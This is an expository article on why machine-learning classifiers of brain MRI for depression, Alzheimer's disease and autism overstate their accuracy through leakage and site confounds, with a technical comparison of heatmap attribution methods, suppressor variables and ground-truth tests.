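The simplest error is to put scans of the same person in both the training and the test data. Tinauer and colleagues, who had 990 scans from 159 patients, or about six each, avoided this by keeping each person's scans together. If they had instead assigned 70 per cent of the scans to training at random, a test scan would have had only a 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, chance that all five of the patient's other scans stayed out of training. Almost every test scan would have had another scan of the same patient in the training set, with the same folds, skull and diagnosis, so a network could have scored well by recognising people. Brima and colleagues note that MRI results are highly sensitive to such leakage, and that classifiers sort people into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups with only modest success when researchers divide the data by person.

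Leakage can also occur when every person has just one scan. If researchers use all the participants to pick the 500 voxels that best separate patients from controls before setting some aside for testing, the test labels influence the model. The same happens if they try 50 versions of a network and report the one that did best on the test set. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, in which researchers make all these choices inside the training data and use the test participants once, for the final score.

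Small samples inflate published accuracy even when nobody makes an error. If a classifier that is right for 60 per cent of people in the long run is tested on 40 people, it has about a 3.5 per cent chance of getting at least 30 right (75 per cent) by luck. If 20 research groups each run such a test, there is about an even chance that at least one gets a result that good, and that result is the most likely to be published. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) attributed part of the variation between published results to small samples in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*.

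Goya-Maldonado and colleagues note that Stolicyn and colleagues classified depression with 75 per cent accuracy in a small sample but only 54 per cent in the much larger UK Biobank. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* (2026) describes a model by Yang and colleagues that was 75 per cent accurate in its training set but had a specificity of 32 per cent in an independent group, meaning that it labelled 68 of every 100 healthy people as depressed. In autism research, *An Autism Spectrum Disorder Identification Method Based on 3D-CNN* cites an accuracy of 93 per cent at one site, whereas multi-site studies had reached 60 to 70 per cent.

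Pooling data from several hospitals gives larger samples but creates a new problem if the hospitals differ in both their scanners and their proportion of patients. For example, if two hospitals each contribute 100 people, a classifier might learn only to recognise the scanner.

| Hospital | Depressed | Healthy | Classifier's label for everyone | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | Depressed | 80 |
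| B | 20 | 80 | Healthy | 80 |

The classifier is right for 160 of 200 people, or 80 per cent, without any information about depression. Sensitivity and specificity are also 80 per cent, so balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem. Ordinary cross-validation does not reveal it either, since both hospitals appear in the training and test data each time. At a third hospital with 50 depressed and 50 healthy people and a scanner like A's, the classifier would call everyone depressed and be right for half of them. Researchers can also detect the problem without a third hospital by keeping 20 depressed and 20 healthy people from each site, so that recognising the scanner gives 40 correct answers out of 80.

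The ENIGMA data had a strong form of this flaw. San Raffaele hospital in Milan supplied 128 patients and no healthy people, while a German population study, SHIP-TREND, supplied 937 healthy people and 312 with depression. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues found that their deep network scored 58 per cent with the sites mixed, but close to 50 per cent when they equalised the number of patients and healthy people within each site. Most of the small advantage over guessing therefore came from recognising sites. In the consortium's earlier study, *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (2024), a simpler classifier's score fell from 62 to 52 per cent after correction with ComBat.

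ComBat did not fully solve the problem for the deep network. With the sites mixed, it lowered the accuracy of a simpler model, a linear support vector machine, from 55 to 48 per cent, but lowered the deep network's accuracy only from 58 to 56 per cent. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues suspect that the network was still using complex differences between sites that ComBat had left in the data. They recommend ComBat only for simpler models.

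### Shortcuts from preprocessing, movement and treatment

Before training a network, researchers usually use software to remove the skull, eyes and skin from each MRI. This step, called skull-stripping, leaves the brain on a black background with a sharp edge that was not in the original image. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that networks were using this edge to classify scans.

One study matched 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease to 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex, then trained the same small network on each of eight versions of the images. Four versions showed the whole head and four showed only the brain. In each group, one version kept the full range of greys and the other three turned every voxel black or white, each using a different brightness threshold. The lowest threshold left little more than the outline of the brain, while the higher ones also showed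 the ventricles and the hippocampus. Black-and-white images contain no information about the texture of grey and white matter, so a network that relied on it should have done much worse on them.

Accuracy on skull-stripped brains hardly changed when the images were reduced from full greyscale to black and white. It was 82 per cent in greyscale and between 78 and 82 per cent in black and white, compared with only 71 per cent for whole heads in greyscale. The heatmaps also suggested that the classifiers relied on the outline of the stripped brains, since the highest scores lay mainly along the edge of the tissue. The average heatmap for the stripped greyscale images correlated at 0.58 with the one for the outline images, but at only 0.13 with the one for whole heads.

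Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its outline contains real information about the illness, and these results alone do not prove that the edge was a shortcut. The Austrian scans provide better evidence. On them, the network trained on stripped brains fell to 73 per cent while the one trained on whole heads stayed at 72, so an advantage of more than ten percentage points almost disappeared. Two of the black-and-white networks for stripped brains dropped to 58 and 52 per cent. Skull-stripping also produced systematically different brain volumes in the Austrian and American data, although the researchers used the same software on both. However, the Austrian patients came from a dementia registry and the healthy people from a separate study of stroke prevention, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

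Head movement is another possible shortcut, especially in functional MRI, where it changes the apparent correlations between the signals of different brain regions. According to *Autistic vs. Control Differences in MRI Scan Quality Across ABIDE-II Sites* (2026), autistic participants moved more than the comparison group across the sites of ABIDE's second release, while other measures of image quality barely differed. A network could therefore appear to detect autism when it is detecting movement, although this finding does not show that any particular classifier does so. Removing the worst scans is an imperfect remedy because the usual quality limits excluded a larger share of the autistic participants. A direct check would test whether recorded movement alone predicts the diagnosis, and whether the network still works on autistic and non-autistic people who moved equally.

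Classifiers can also use other differences between patients and controls. In one of the two data sets in the 2026 schizophrenia study that reached 80 per cent, the patients and the healthy people differed significantly in age and sex, both of which affect the brain. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2023) found that its classifier made fewer mistakes about patients who took more psychiatric medication. These patients may have been more severely ill, or the classifier may have picked up effects of the drugs. If it was the drugs, the classifier would be least reliable for people who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis.

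### The dispute over depression

Classifiers for depression have performed poorly on pooled data, and Winter and colleagues also found poor results in data collected more consistently. Their study included 856 patients and 945 healthy people at two German sites that used the same protocol and matched scanner settings. Trained interviewers made the diagnoses in structured interviews. The researchers had several kinds of MRI for most participants and trained 2.4 million models, using nested cross-validation throughout. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 48 to 62 per cent. Two short questionnaires, one on childhood maltreatment and one on current social support, each reached about 71 per cent.

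They also asked how far unreliable diagnoses could explain the result. If two psychiatrists often disagree about who is depressed, even a perfect classifier will seem to make errors. A standard formula estimates what the correlation between predictions and diagnoses would be if the diagnoses were perfectly reliable:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

An accuracy of 61.5 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 when the groups are equal in size. Winter and colleagues took 0.28 as the reliability of a depression diagnosis, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Dividing the correlation by the square root of 0.28, which is 0.53, raises it to 0.43 and the accuracy to about 72 per cent. The best combination of models reached 73 per cent. This correction is generous, since 0.28 is at the low end of published estimates and structured interviews tend to be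 more reliable than ordinary ones. It also adjusts only the final predictions, so it does not estimate what a model might have learned from better training labels.

The main reply is that researchers have looked for one pattern where there are many. Zhao, Nooner and colleagues (2024), in *The Transition From Homogeneous to Heterogeneous Machine Learning in Neuropsychiatric Research*, note that functional MRI studies of mental disorders commonly report less than 70 per cent accuracy, whereas 503 AI models for medical images of all kinds averaged 91 per cent. They argue that the link between brain and behaviour may differ from person to person. In a study of 6,839 American children, for example, weaker coupling between two brain networks was associated with better cognitive performance in high-income households and worse performance in low-income ones. A model that learns a single rule for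 all the children would average these opposite effects and might find almost no relationship. Zhao and colleagues propose models whose rule can change with a person's age, sex or circumstances.

On this account, small studies may also report higher accuracy because their participants are more alike. A study by Drysdale and colleagues gives this some support. They sorted people with depression into four groups and trained a separate model for each to predict who would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain. The separate models did better than a single model for everybody. But simpler groupings have not improved diagnosis. Winter and colleagues restricted their analysis to men, to women, to people aged 24 to 28, to patients with current symptoms and to those with repeated episodes, and accuracy never exceeded 62 per cent. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues also found no improvement when they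 divided patients by sex, age at onset, number of episodes or use of antidepressants. Smaller groups leave less data for training, so these failures do not rule out finer subtypes. However, Goya-Maldonado and colleagues point out that most proposed subtypes come from small samples, which also produced the inflated accuracies, and that few have been replicated.

Others hope that richer data will improve accuracy, as Kraus, Sampathgiri and Mittal (2024) argue in a comment, *Accurate Machine Learning Prediction in Psychiatry Needs the Right Kind of Information*. In *Multi-modal MRI for objective diagnosis and outcome prediction in depression* (2024), combining several kinds of MRI gave better diagnoses than any one kind. Winter and colleagues tried this in their larger sample and found no gain over the best single kind. The success of their questionnaires suggests that the missing information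 may be in a person's history and surroundings rather than in the scan. A classifier that used this information might be more accurate, but its accuracy would no longer be evidence that depression is visible in the brain.

### What an explanation can and cannot repair

Explanations have helped researchers catch shortcuts. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Attribution maps showed that the networks relied on the edges of the image and the outline of the diaphragm instead of the lungs, which is clearly wrong even without a medical theory. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that many other groups had used the same public images. Once researchers know about a shortcut, they can change the preprocessing, balance the data or collect new scans.

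Brain scans seldom give such clear warnings. A neurologist who saw only the heatmaps for skull-stripped brains might have mistaken the bright edge for shrinkage of the cortex, a reasonable sign of Alzheimer's disease. Tinauer and colleagues needed altered images and scans from another country to show that something was wrong. Scanner effects can be even harder to see, because a difference in contrast may be spread over the whole image instead of appearing in one spot. Researchers in the ENIGMA study found the site effect by comparing different ways to divide the data, not by looking at a heatmap. A heatmap may also highlight a suppressor variable, which has no link to the diagnosis and only helps the network cancel noise.

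When Goya-Maldonado and colleagues removed the differences between sites, which a classifier can use as a shortcut, they found almost no other signal to explain. Software will still draw a heatmap with bright areas for a classifier that is right 51 per cent of the time, because it ranks whatever influenced the output. Zhao and colleagues point out that even if a classifier is 70 per cent accurate, the brain markers that researchers extract from it do not apply to roughly 30 per cent of new people. Maps from highly accurate classifiers may also be unstable. Those of Brima and colleagues changed with the design of the network and the group of patients. Their explanations of the clinical data were steadier, and in both groups the most important item was the score on a short test of memory and thinking. Doctors use such tests to diagnose dementia, however, so this result partly reflects how they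 assigned the labels.

Labels are uncertain in neurology too. Tinauer and colleagues cite estimates that doctors' diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease have a sensitivity of 71 to 87 per cent and a specificity of 44 to 71 per cent. But biological tests can reveal and correct these errors, and *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions* (Ben-Jaafar, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also lists markers for Parkinson's disease, stroke and brain tumours. Depression has no such test, so even a faithful explanation of how the network reproduced the interviewers' diagnoses can't show whether those diagnoses were correct.

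## How heatmap methods work and what their mathematics allows them to show

The numbers in a heatmap mean different things depending on the method that calculated them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every such method relies on assumptions, which researchers should report with the map. One of the most important is the choice of baseline, the image or value with which the method compares the patient's scan.

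In the formulas, x is the scan, xᵢ is the brightness of voxel i, and f(x) is the network's score for one diagnosis before the last step turns the scores into probabilities.

### Gradients

The plain gradient is the slope of the score with respect to one voxel:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient at voxel i measures how much the classifier's score would change, per unit of brightness, if that voxel became very slightly brighter and every other voxel stayed the same. A single backward pass computes the gradient at every voxel, using the same backpropagation as in training. The method uses no baseline because it compares the scan only with near-copies of itself.

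This narrow comparison leads to what Munroe and colleagues call the saturation problem. If a network's score rises by one point as a patient loses the first millilitre of hippocampal tissue and then stays level, the gradient is zero for a patient who has lost two millilitres, even though the loss raised the score. Gradient maps also tend to look speckled because voxels with almost the same brightness can have very different gradients.

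SmoothGrad reduces the speckle. It makes m copies of the scan, adds different random noise ε to each, and averages their gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + ε₁, x + ε₂, …, x + εₘ

SmoothGrad averages the sensitivity of the score over noisy copies of the scan. It needs no baseline, but the researcher must choose the strength of the noise. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothGrad was more accurate on brain MRI than LRP and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation instead cleans up the map by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network. Munroe and colleagues cite evidence that its maps do not depend on the network's higher layers, which is a serious fault in an explanation of that network.

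### Contributions and the choice of baseline

A slope is not a contribution. A voxel can have a steep slope and still have added little to this patient's score. Input × Gradient therefore multiplies the two:

Input × Gradientᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this is exactly how much the score would fall if voxel i were set to zero. The formula therefore uses a baseline of zero, even though the researcher never chose one.

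Integrated gradients makes the baseline explicit. The method starts from a baseline image x′ and turns it into the patient's scan in small steps, adding up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight path from x′ to x

This makes the voxel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in the classifier's score between the scan and the baseline. It also solves the saturation problem. For the patient who lost two millilitres of hippocampus, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from "no loss" and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the two millilitres lost gives 1, the full point that the loss added.

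Many programs use an image of zeros as the baseline. In a raw MRI, zero means no signal, as in the air around the head, so this baseline is a scan with no brain in it. Because the network never trained on such an image, its score for one has no clinical meaning. A zero baseline also gives dark structures low scores, even if the network relied on them heavily. For example, fluid is almost black on the most common kind of structural MRI, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero in an enlarged ventricle.

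Zero can also mean different things in different studies. On the standard CT scale, zero is the density of water. If researchers rescale every MRI to an average brightness of zero, zero is a medium grey, so the same program compares the scan with a different reference. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives to zero, including the average of the data, a blurred image and a sample of real cases. An average healthy brain is a more sensible reference for a diagnosis because the scores then explain why the patient's result differs from a healthy one. But an average of many brains is blurred and doesn't look like any real scan either.

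### Passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the final score and shares it out layer by layer until it reaches the voxels. If a unit u has activation a_u and feeds unit v through the weight w_uv, its share of the relevance R is:

R_u = sum over v of R_v × (a_u × w_uv) / (sum over all units u′ that feed v of a_u′ × w_u′v)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each unit credit in proportion to what it contributed, so the voxel scores measure shares of the output under this particular rule. A unit with an activation of zero gets no credit, so the baseline is again zero. In networks without constant terms, whose only non-linear step sets negative values to zero, the basic form of LRP gives the same map as Input × Gradient. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues question LRP's usefulness because of this equivalence. The rule also divides by the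 sum of the contributions, which can be close to zero and make the relevance scores extremely large. One variant adds a small number ε to the denominator to prevent this, and another treats positive and negative contributions separately. Both have settings that can change the map.

Grad-CAM stops at a late layer instead of returning to the voxels. That layer contains several filtered images, or channels, and Aₖ(u) is the value of channel k at position u. The method first gives each channel a weight and then adds the channels together:

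αₖ = average over all positions u of ∂f/∂Aₖ(u)

map(u) = sum over k of αₖ × Aₖ(u), with negative results set to zero

The map shows where the layer detected features that, on average, raise the score for the diagnosis. Its implicit baseline is a position with no features. The last step removes evidence against the diagnosis.

The map is also coarse. If a network halves each side of the image five times, a scan of 256 × 256 × 176 voxels shrinks to about 8 × 8 × 6 cells, each about 32 millimetres across. One cell can contain much of the hippocampus along with a good deal of other tissue, and enlarging the map to fit the scan adds no detail. Averaging the gradients causes a further problem in networks that keep positions separate. In these networks, the same feature can raise the score in the temporal lobe and lower it in the cerebellum, and the two effects may cancel in αₖ. Averaging does no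 harm in a network that itself averages each channel over the whole image, because position then makes no difference to the score.

### Covering parts of the scan

Occlusion requires no access to the inside of the network. The researcher replaces one patch of the scan with a fixed value and records the change:

occlusion score = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

Occlusion measures how far the classifier's score falls when a patch of the scan is replaced with another value, called the baseline. A black square in a brain scan looks like a hole, perhaps from a stroke or an operation. Munroe and colleagues warn that the altered scan no longer resembles the training data, so the output may have changed because the scan looks unusual. Occlusion can also miss information that is present in two parts of the brain. If the classifier can make a diagnosis from either hippocampus, covering only the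 left one changes nothing.

LIME covers many random combinations of patches and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Each patch's score is its coefficient in that model, which describes the average effect of leaving the patch uncovered.

SHAP comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members in 1953. Features join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it causes on arrival. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

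φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of features added before feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. With 100 brain regions there are more than 10³⁰ possible sets, so software estimates the average from a sample.

Deciding what "known" means is difficult because the network always needs a complete scan. The interventional version fills in missing features with values from other people and ignores how features vary together, so it may combine a huge left ventricle with a tiny right one. The observational version uses values that are likely given the known features. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the interventional score is wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), which makes the average person the baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that Shapley values are unique only once v is chosen, and that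 different choices give different values for the same model.

Heatmap methods can be expected to disagree because they make so many different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that tested six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same output.

### A disease region and a nuisance region

An example with only two regions shows a problem that all these baselines leave open. Region 1 records the disease plus a nuisance, such as an effect of head movement, and region 2 records only the nuisance:

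x₁ = z + n

x₂ = n

Here z is +1 in patients and −1 in healthy people, and the two groups are equally common. The nuisance n is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, and is independent of the disease. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used an example of this form, with heartbeat as the nuisance, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

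A classifier that uses only region 1 is right for 69 per cent of people, because the nuisance often outweighs the effect of the disease, and one that uses only region 2 is right for 50 per cent. The classifier f(x) = x₁ − x₂ is right for everyone, because it equals z. Region 2 is therefore a suppressor variable, useful only for cancelling the nuisance in region 1.

Suppressors are probably common in real data. A large head usually contains a large hippocampus, so a network has to account for head size to detect whether a hippocampus has shrunk. If head size has no link to Alzheimer's disease, it is a suppressor, and a heatmap may highlight the edge of the brain.

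Take a patient with z = 1 and n = 2. Region 1 reads 3, region 2 reads 2, and the output is 1. The methods give these scores:

| Method | Scan compared with | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A slightly altered copy | 1 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | 1 | −1 |
| Input × Gradient | Zero | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 3 | −2 |
| LRP, basic rule | Zero | 3 | −2 |
| Occlusion | Zero | 3 | −2 |
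| SHAP, interventional | The average person | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, observational | People with the same known values | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The slopes are 1 for region 1 and −1 for region 2 everywhere, so SmoothGrad's added noise doesn't change its map. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the region's distance from the baseline, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × (−1) = −2, and these add up to the output of 1. For observational SHAP, someone who knows only that region 1 is 3 would expect an output of 0.64. Learning region 2's value then raises the expected output by 0.36 to 1, but learning it first changes nothing, so region 2 gets the average of the two changes, 0.18. If the two regions are two positions in one channel, Grad-CAM gives a blank map because their slopes average to zero.

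Every other method in the list marks region 2, as would a counterfactual image. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that this also happens when the two regions share only part of their noise.

The map can be even more misleading for another patient with the same disease and the same output. If z = 1 and n = −2, the regions have values of −1 and −2, and integrated gradients gives (−1, 2). All the evidence for the disease appears to come from region 2, while the diseased region seems to count against it. Software that displays only positive scores would highlight only region 2, which is the wrong region. The variant of LRP that ignores negative contributions gives (1, 0) for the first patient, which looks correct, but (0, 1) for the second.

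In this example zero is the average value in each region, so it is a much more reasonable baseline than a black image. A different baseline can still change the scores. If the baseline is a healthy person without the nuisance, whose values are (−1, 0), the first patient's scores are (4, −2). If it is a healthy person with the same nuisance, whose values are (1, 2), the scores are (2, 0) and region 2 disappears from the map. Researchers seldom have a healthy scan that matches a patient's in every respect except the disease.

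Deep networks are not linear, but a network whose only nonlinear step is setting negative values to zero behaves like a linear model for small changes around any given scan. It therefore has the same problem, and the weights can differ from patient to patient. The problem also affects models that people consider transparent. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best linear classifier has only two weights, and it gives a channel with no information about the condition twice the weight of the informative one. A doctor who ranked the channels by weight would put the uninformative one first.

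### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues trace the mistake to reading the weights of a discriminative model as if they showed where the disease appears in the brain, when only a generative model can show that. They proved that every linear classifier of this kind has exactly one matching generative model, whose parameters they call the activation pattern. For a classifier with a single output, the pattern is:

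patternᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and Var is the variance. The pattern shows how much region i changes, on average, when the output rises by one. To calculate it from the weights, one multiplies them by the covariances of the regions. In the two-region example, region 1 has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, region 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The output has a variance of 1. With weights of 1 and −1:

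pattern₁ = (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 1 = 1

pattern₂ = (4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 1 = 0

The weights (1, −1) have become the pattern (1, 0), which marks only the diseased region. This also holds when the cancellation is imperfect. If each region also has independent noise with variance 4, the best weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, and the pattern for region 2 is still zero.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on simulated recordings from 64 channels, in which an unrelated signal was much stronger than the one of interest. Across 100 data sets, the weights of three classifiers had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true location of the signal, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the patterns. In real EEG recordings, a single source in the brain could account almost perfectly for each pattern, with correlations of at least 0.96, but only poorly for the weights. Researchers still use the transformation.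 *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applied it to the connections between 400 brain regions.

Weights do not always mislead. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals to recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of one patient with epilepsy. Two linear classifiers gave weight to electrodes without a signal only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and even then these electrodes were rarely among the ten with the most weight. This is somewhat reassuring for diseases with obvious effects on the brain, but much less so for depression, where classifiers find very little signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also admit that it is hard to know whether the signal in a real data set is strong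 or weak compared with the noise.

A pattern will mark noisy regions if the classifier is poor, because noise remains in the classifier's output. Patterns also cannot separate brain processes that occur together. Most importantly, they do not show what the classifier used. For example, a third region might record the disease with some noise of its own, x₃ = z + m. The perfect classifier gives this region a weight of zero because the first two are enough, but its pattern value is 1. For classifiers fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each voxel and the diagnosis, which researchers can calculate without training a classifier. A pattern map is therefore much like a traditional comparison of patients with healthy people. It is informative about the disease but does little to explain why this classifier reached its result.

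The original transformation also gives one map for the whole data set and works only for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts it to single cases with a method named PatternLocal. The method first fits a linear model around one patient's scan, as LIME does. It then gives more weight to training scans that resemble the patient's and calculates how each region varies with the linear model's output.

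PatternLocal was tested on a problem in which the label depends on whether the signals in two regions have the same sign, while a third region records only a nuisance that contaminates the first two. For a person whose signals are 2 and −1, the gradient is proportional to (−1, 2, 3), so the nuisance region gets the highest score. PatternLocal gave that region almost no score on average. However, the method needs enough training scans that resemble the patient's, which is hard to meet when a study has a few hundred participants and a million voxels per scan.

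### Whether an explanation should mark a suppressor

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider it an error to mark region 2. They blame the practice of inventing an explanation algorithm first and then showing that it seems useful on selected examples. Nobody has stated what a correct map would contain, so the algorithm ends up defining what it is supposed to measure. They want researchers to start with what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers.

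Wilming and colleagues propose the statistical association property as a minimum standard. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already defined importance this way. Region 2 has no such association, so its score must be zero. The gradient, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and both common forms of SHAP all fail this standard. Wilming and colleagues found four approaches that meet it in their example, including the activation pattern. All four use the statistics of the training data, whereas most heatmap methods examine only the model.

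Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that people rely on this property whenever they use a heatmap to check a model, discover signs of disease or choose a target for treatment. A doctor who sees region 2 highlighted will wrongly conclude either that it is diseased or that the classifier is faulty. The usual tests of faithfulness do not prevent these mistakes, because they remove a feature and check whether accuracy falls. Removing region 2 lowers accuracy from 100 to 69 per cent, so a map that marks it passes.

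Such a map should pass, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in terms of the model, not the disease. The classifier does subtract region 2, so a map that left it out would misdescribe the calculation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed the features that each version ranked highest. The applicants' predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional version, which gives credit only to features the model uses. In a simulation where the response to cancer drugs depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational version found more of the 40 because it spreads credit among correlated features. It can also give credit to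 a feature that is not in the model, as it did with body mass index in a model of mortality. However, observational SHAP does not solve the suppressor problem, since it still gives region 2 a score of 0.18.

No single map can satisfy both standards. Under a widely accepted rule called sensitivity, if two inputs differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero score. The scans (3, 2) and (3, 0) differ only in region 2, and their outputs are 1 and 3. Sensitivity therefore requires a non-zero score for region 2, but the statistical association property requires a score of zero.

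Haufe, Wilming and colleagues also question whether the classifier "uses" region 2 in any ordinary sense. When the nuisance increases in a real person, both regions change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits region 2 alone, which can produce an impossible scan. No person in the example could have the values (3, 0), because z would have to be 3. This is a good reason not to read the map as a description of the brain, but the map may still describe the classifier correctly.

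The two kinds of map show different things, so researchers could publish both. If a region has a large weight but no pattern, the classifier is probably using it to correct for something else. A region with a pattern but no weight may be diseased even though the classifier did not use it. A region with both could reflect the disease or a shortcut, since a scanner effect that correlates with the diagnosis is statistically associated with it, just as a shrunken hippocampus is. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues therefore describe statistical association as necessary but not sufficient.

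Suppressors also weaken the case for rejecting an output when the heatmap is brightest outside the brain, which had seemed the safest use of a heatmap. The network may be using the background to estimate the scanner's noise and subtract it, which would make its diagnosis more reliable. A neurologist can investigate by measuring whether the marked area differs between patients with confirmed disease and healthy people. In psychiatry, where the only labels are interviewers' diagnoses, the same comparison can identify a suppressor, but it cannot show that a region that differs between the groups is related to the illness.

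## Experiments that test heatmaps against known answers

Two heatmap methods can give opposite accounts of the same network, and the maps alone don't show which to believe. Siegel and colleagues ran into this problem with a network they trained to estimate people's age from FLAIR scans, a type of MRI on which lesions look bright. Researchers call this estimate "brain age" and treat one well above a person's real age as a possible sign of disease. The team made heatmaps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and for people without it who were similar in age, sex, income and genetic background. The area around the ventricles did more to raise the estimate in patients than in the comparison group when measured with LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, but less when measured with SmoothGrad and Input × Gradient. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network trained from a different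 random start.

The ventricles widen in multiple sclerosis as well as with age. If LRP is right, the network wrongly treated this sign of the disease as ageing, whereas if SmoothGrad is right, it had learned to discount it. In principle both could be correct, because SmoothGrad measures slopes and so can be affected by the saturation problem. But DeepLift, which largely avoids that problem by comparing each scan with an average one, gave results that agreed with SmoothGrad's.

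### Building tasks with a known answer

To find out which heatmap methods to trust, researchers need a task for which they know what part of the scan the network must use. Earlier tests inserted artificial lesions into scans, but a network may respond differently to an inserted patch than to anything in a real brain. Siegel and colleagues instead used unaltered scans and chose prediction tasks for which they knew the relevant brain regions. They used MRI from about 45,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested the methods in four stages.

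| Stage | What the network predicts | Where a good map should be bright |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of ten regional measures, such as the volume of the left hippocampus | That region |
| 2 | One of two artificial diseases | The two regions that define the disease |
| 3 | Total volume of lesions in the white matter | The person's own lesions, as outlined by software |
| 4 | Age | No exact answer, but 17 regions known to change with age |

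The first artificial disease consisted of a large surface area in one fold of the frontal lobe and a small caudate, a structure deep in the brain. The network classified 83 per cent of people correctly, compared with 75 per cent if everyone were labelled healthy.

The regional measures needed an extra step. Brain regions tend to grow and shrink together, so a network can estimate the volume of the hippocampus fairly well from the ventricles. If a heatmap then marked the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the map was wrong or the network had really used them. The team therefore subtracted the part of each measure that the rest of the brain predicts:

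corrected volume = measured volume − volume predicted from other regions

Suppose a man's left hippocampus measures 3.4 millilitres, while the average among people whose other regions resemble his is 3.7. The network has to predict the difference, −0.3. To calculate the expected volume, the researchers took 99 measurements of deep structures, removed any of the hippocampus itself, and reduced the rest to a smaller number of principal components, which are combinations that capture the main ways in which brains differ, such as overall size. For measures of the cortex, they started from 444 measurements. They judged the number of components by eye, stopping when the corrected measure correlated mainly with voxels in its own region.

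They then checked the correction by blanking out the target region in every scan and training new networks on the result. For the hippocampus, the network trained on whole brains explained 72 per cent of the variation between people, and the one trained without the hippocampus explained 4 per cent. For the pallidum, another deep structure, the figure fell from 74 per cent to zero. For the brain stem it fell only from 77 to 31 per cent, so that region does not provide a clean test. The paper gives the margin blanked out around each region as 2 millimetres in some passages and 20 in another, so it is unclear how much neighbouring tissue the check rules out.

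The collapse shows that the rest of the brain is not enough to make the prediction, but a network given the whole scan may still use it. A corrected volume is the difference between the hippocampus's measured volume and the volume expected from other regions, so the network has to use information from those regions too. They are suppressor variables, because the correction removes their linear correlation with the target but leaves them useful for predicting it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, although their main text treats any score outside the target as an error of the method. They argue that in medicine a map should favour regions directly related to the target. By that standard, a map can score worse for highlighting regions the network did use.

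### Scores for LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

The researchers ignored whether a score was positive or negative, smoothed each map slightly and kept only the highest 1 per cent of values. Their main measure was relevance mass accuracy:

relevance mass accuracy = total score inside the target region / total score in the whole map

A map that spread its scores evenly over the brain would put 1 per cent of its total score in a region that fills 1 per cent of the brain. The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the target ranks among the three highest-scoring regions. The false positive rate is the share of cases in which the map has high scores more than 2 centimetres from the target. A score is high if it exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 centimetres of the target.

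The supplement gives the two rates for eight regional measures, excluding the brain stem and the ventricles. It covers four versions of LRP, each of which uses different rules for different layers. The Grad-CAM figures below are for the last layer, the usual choice.

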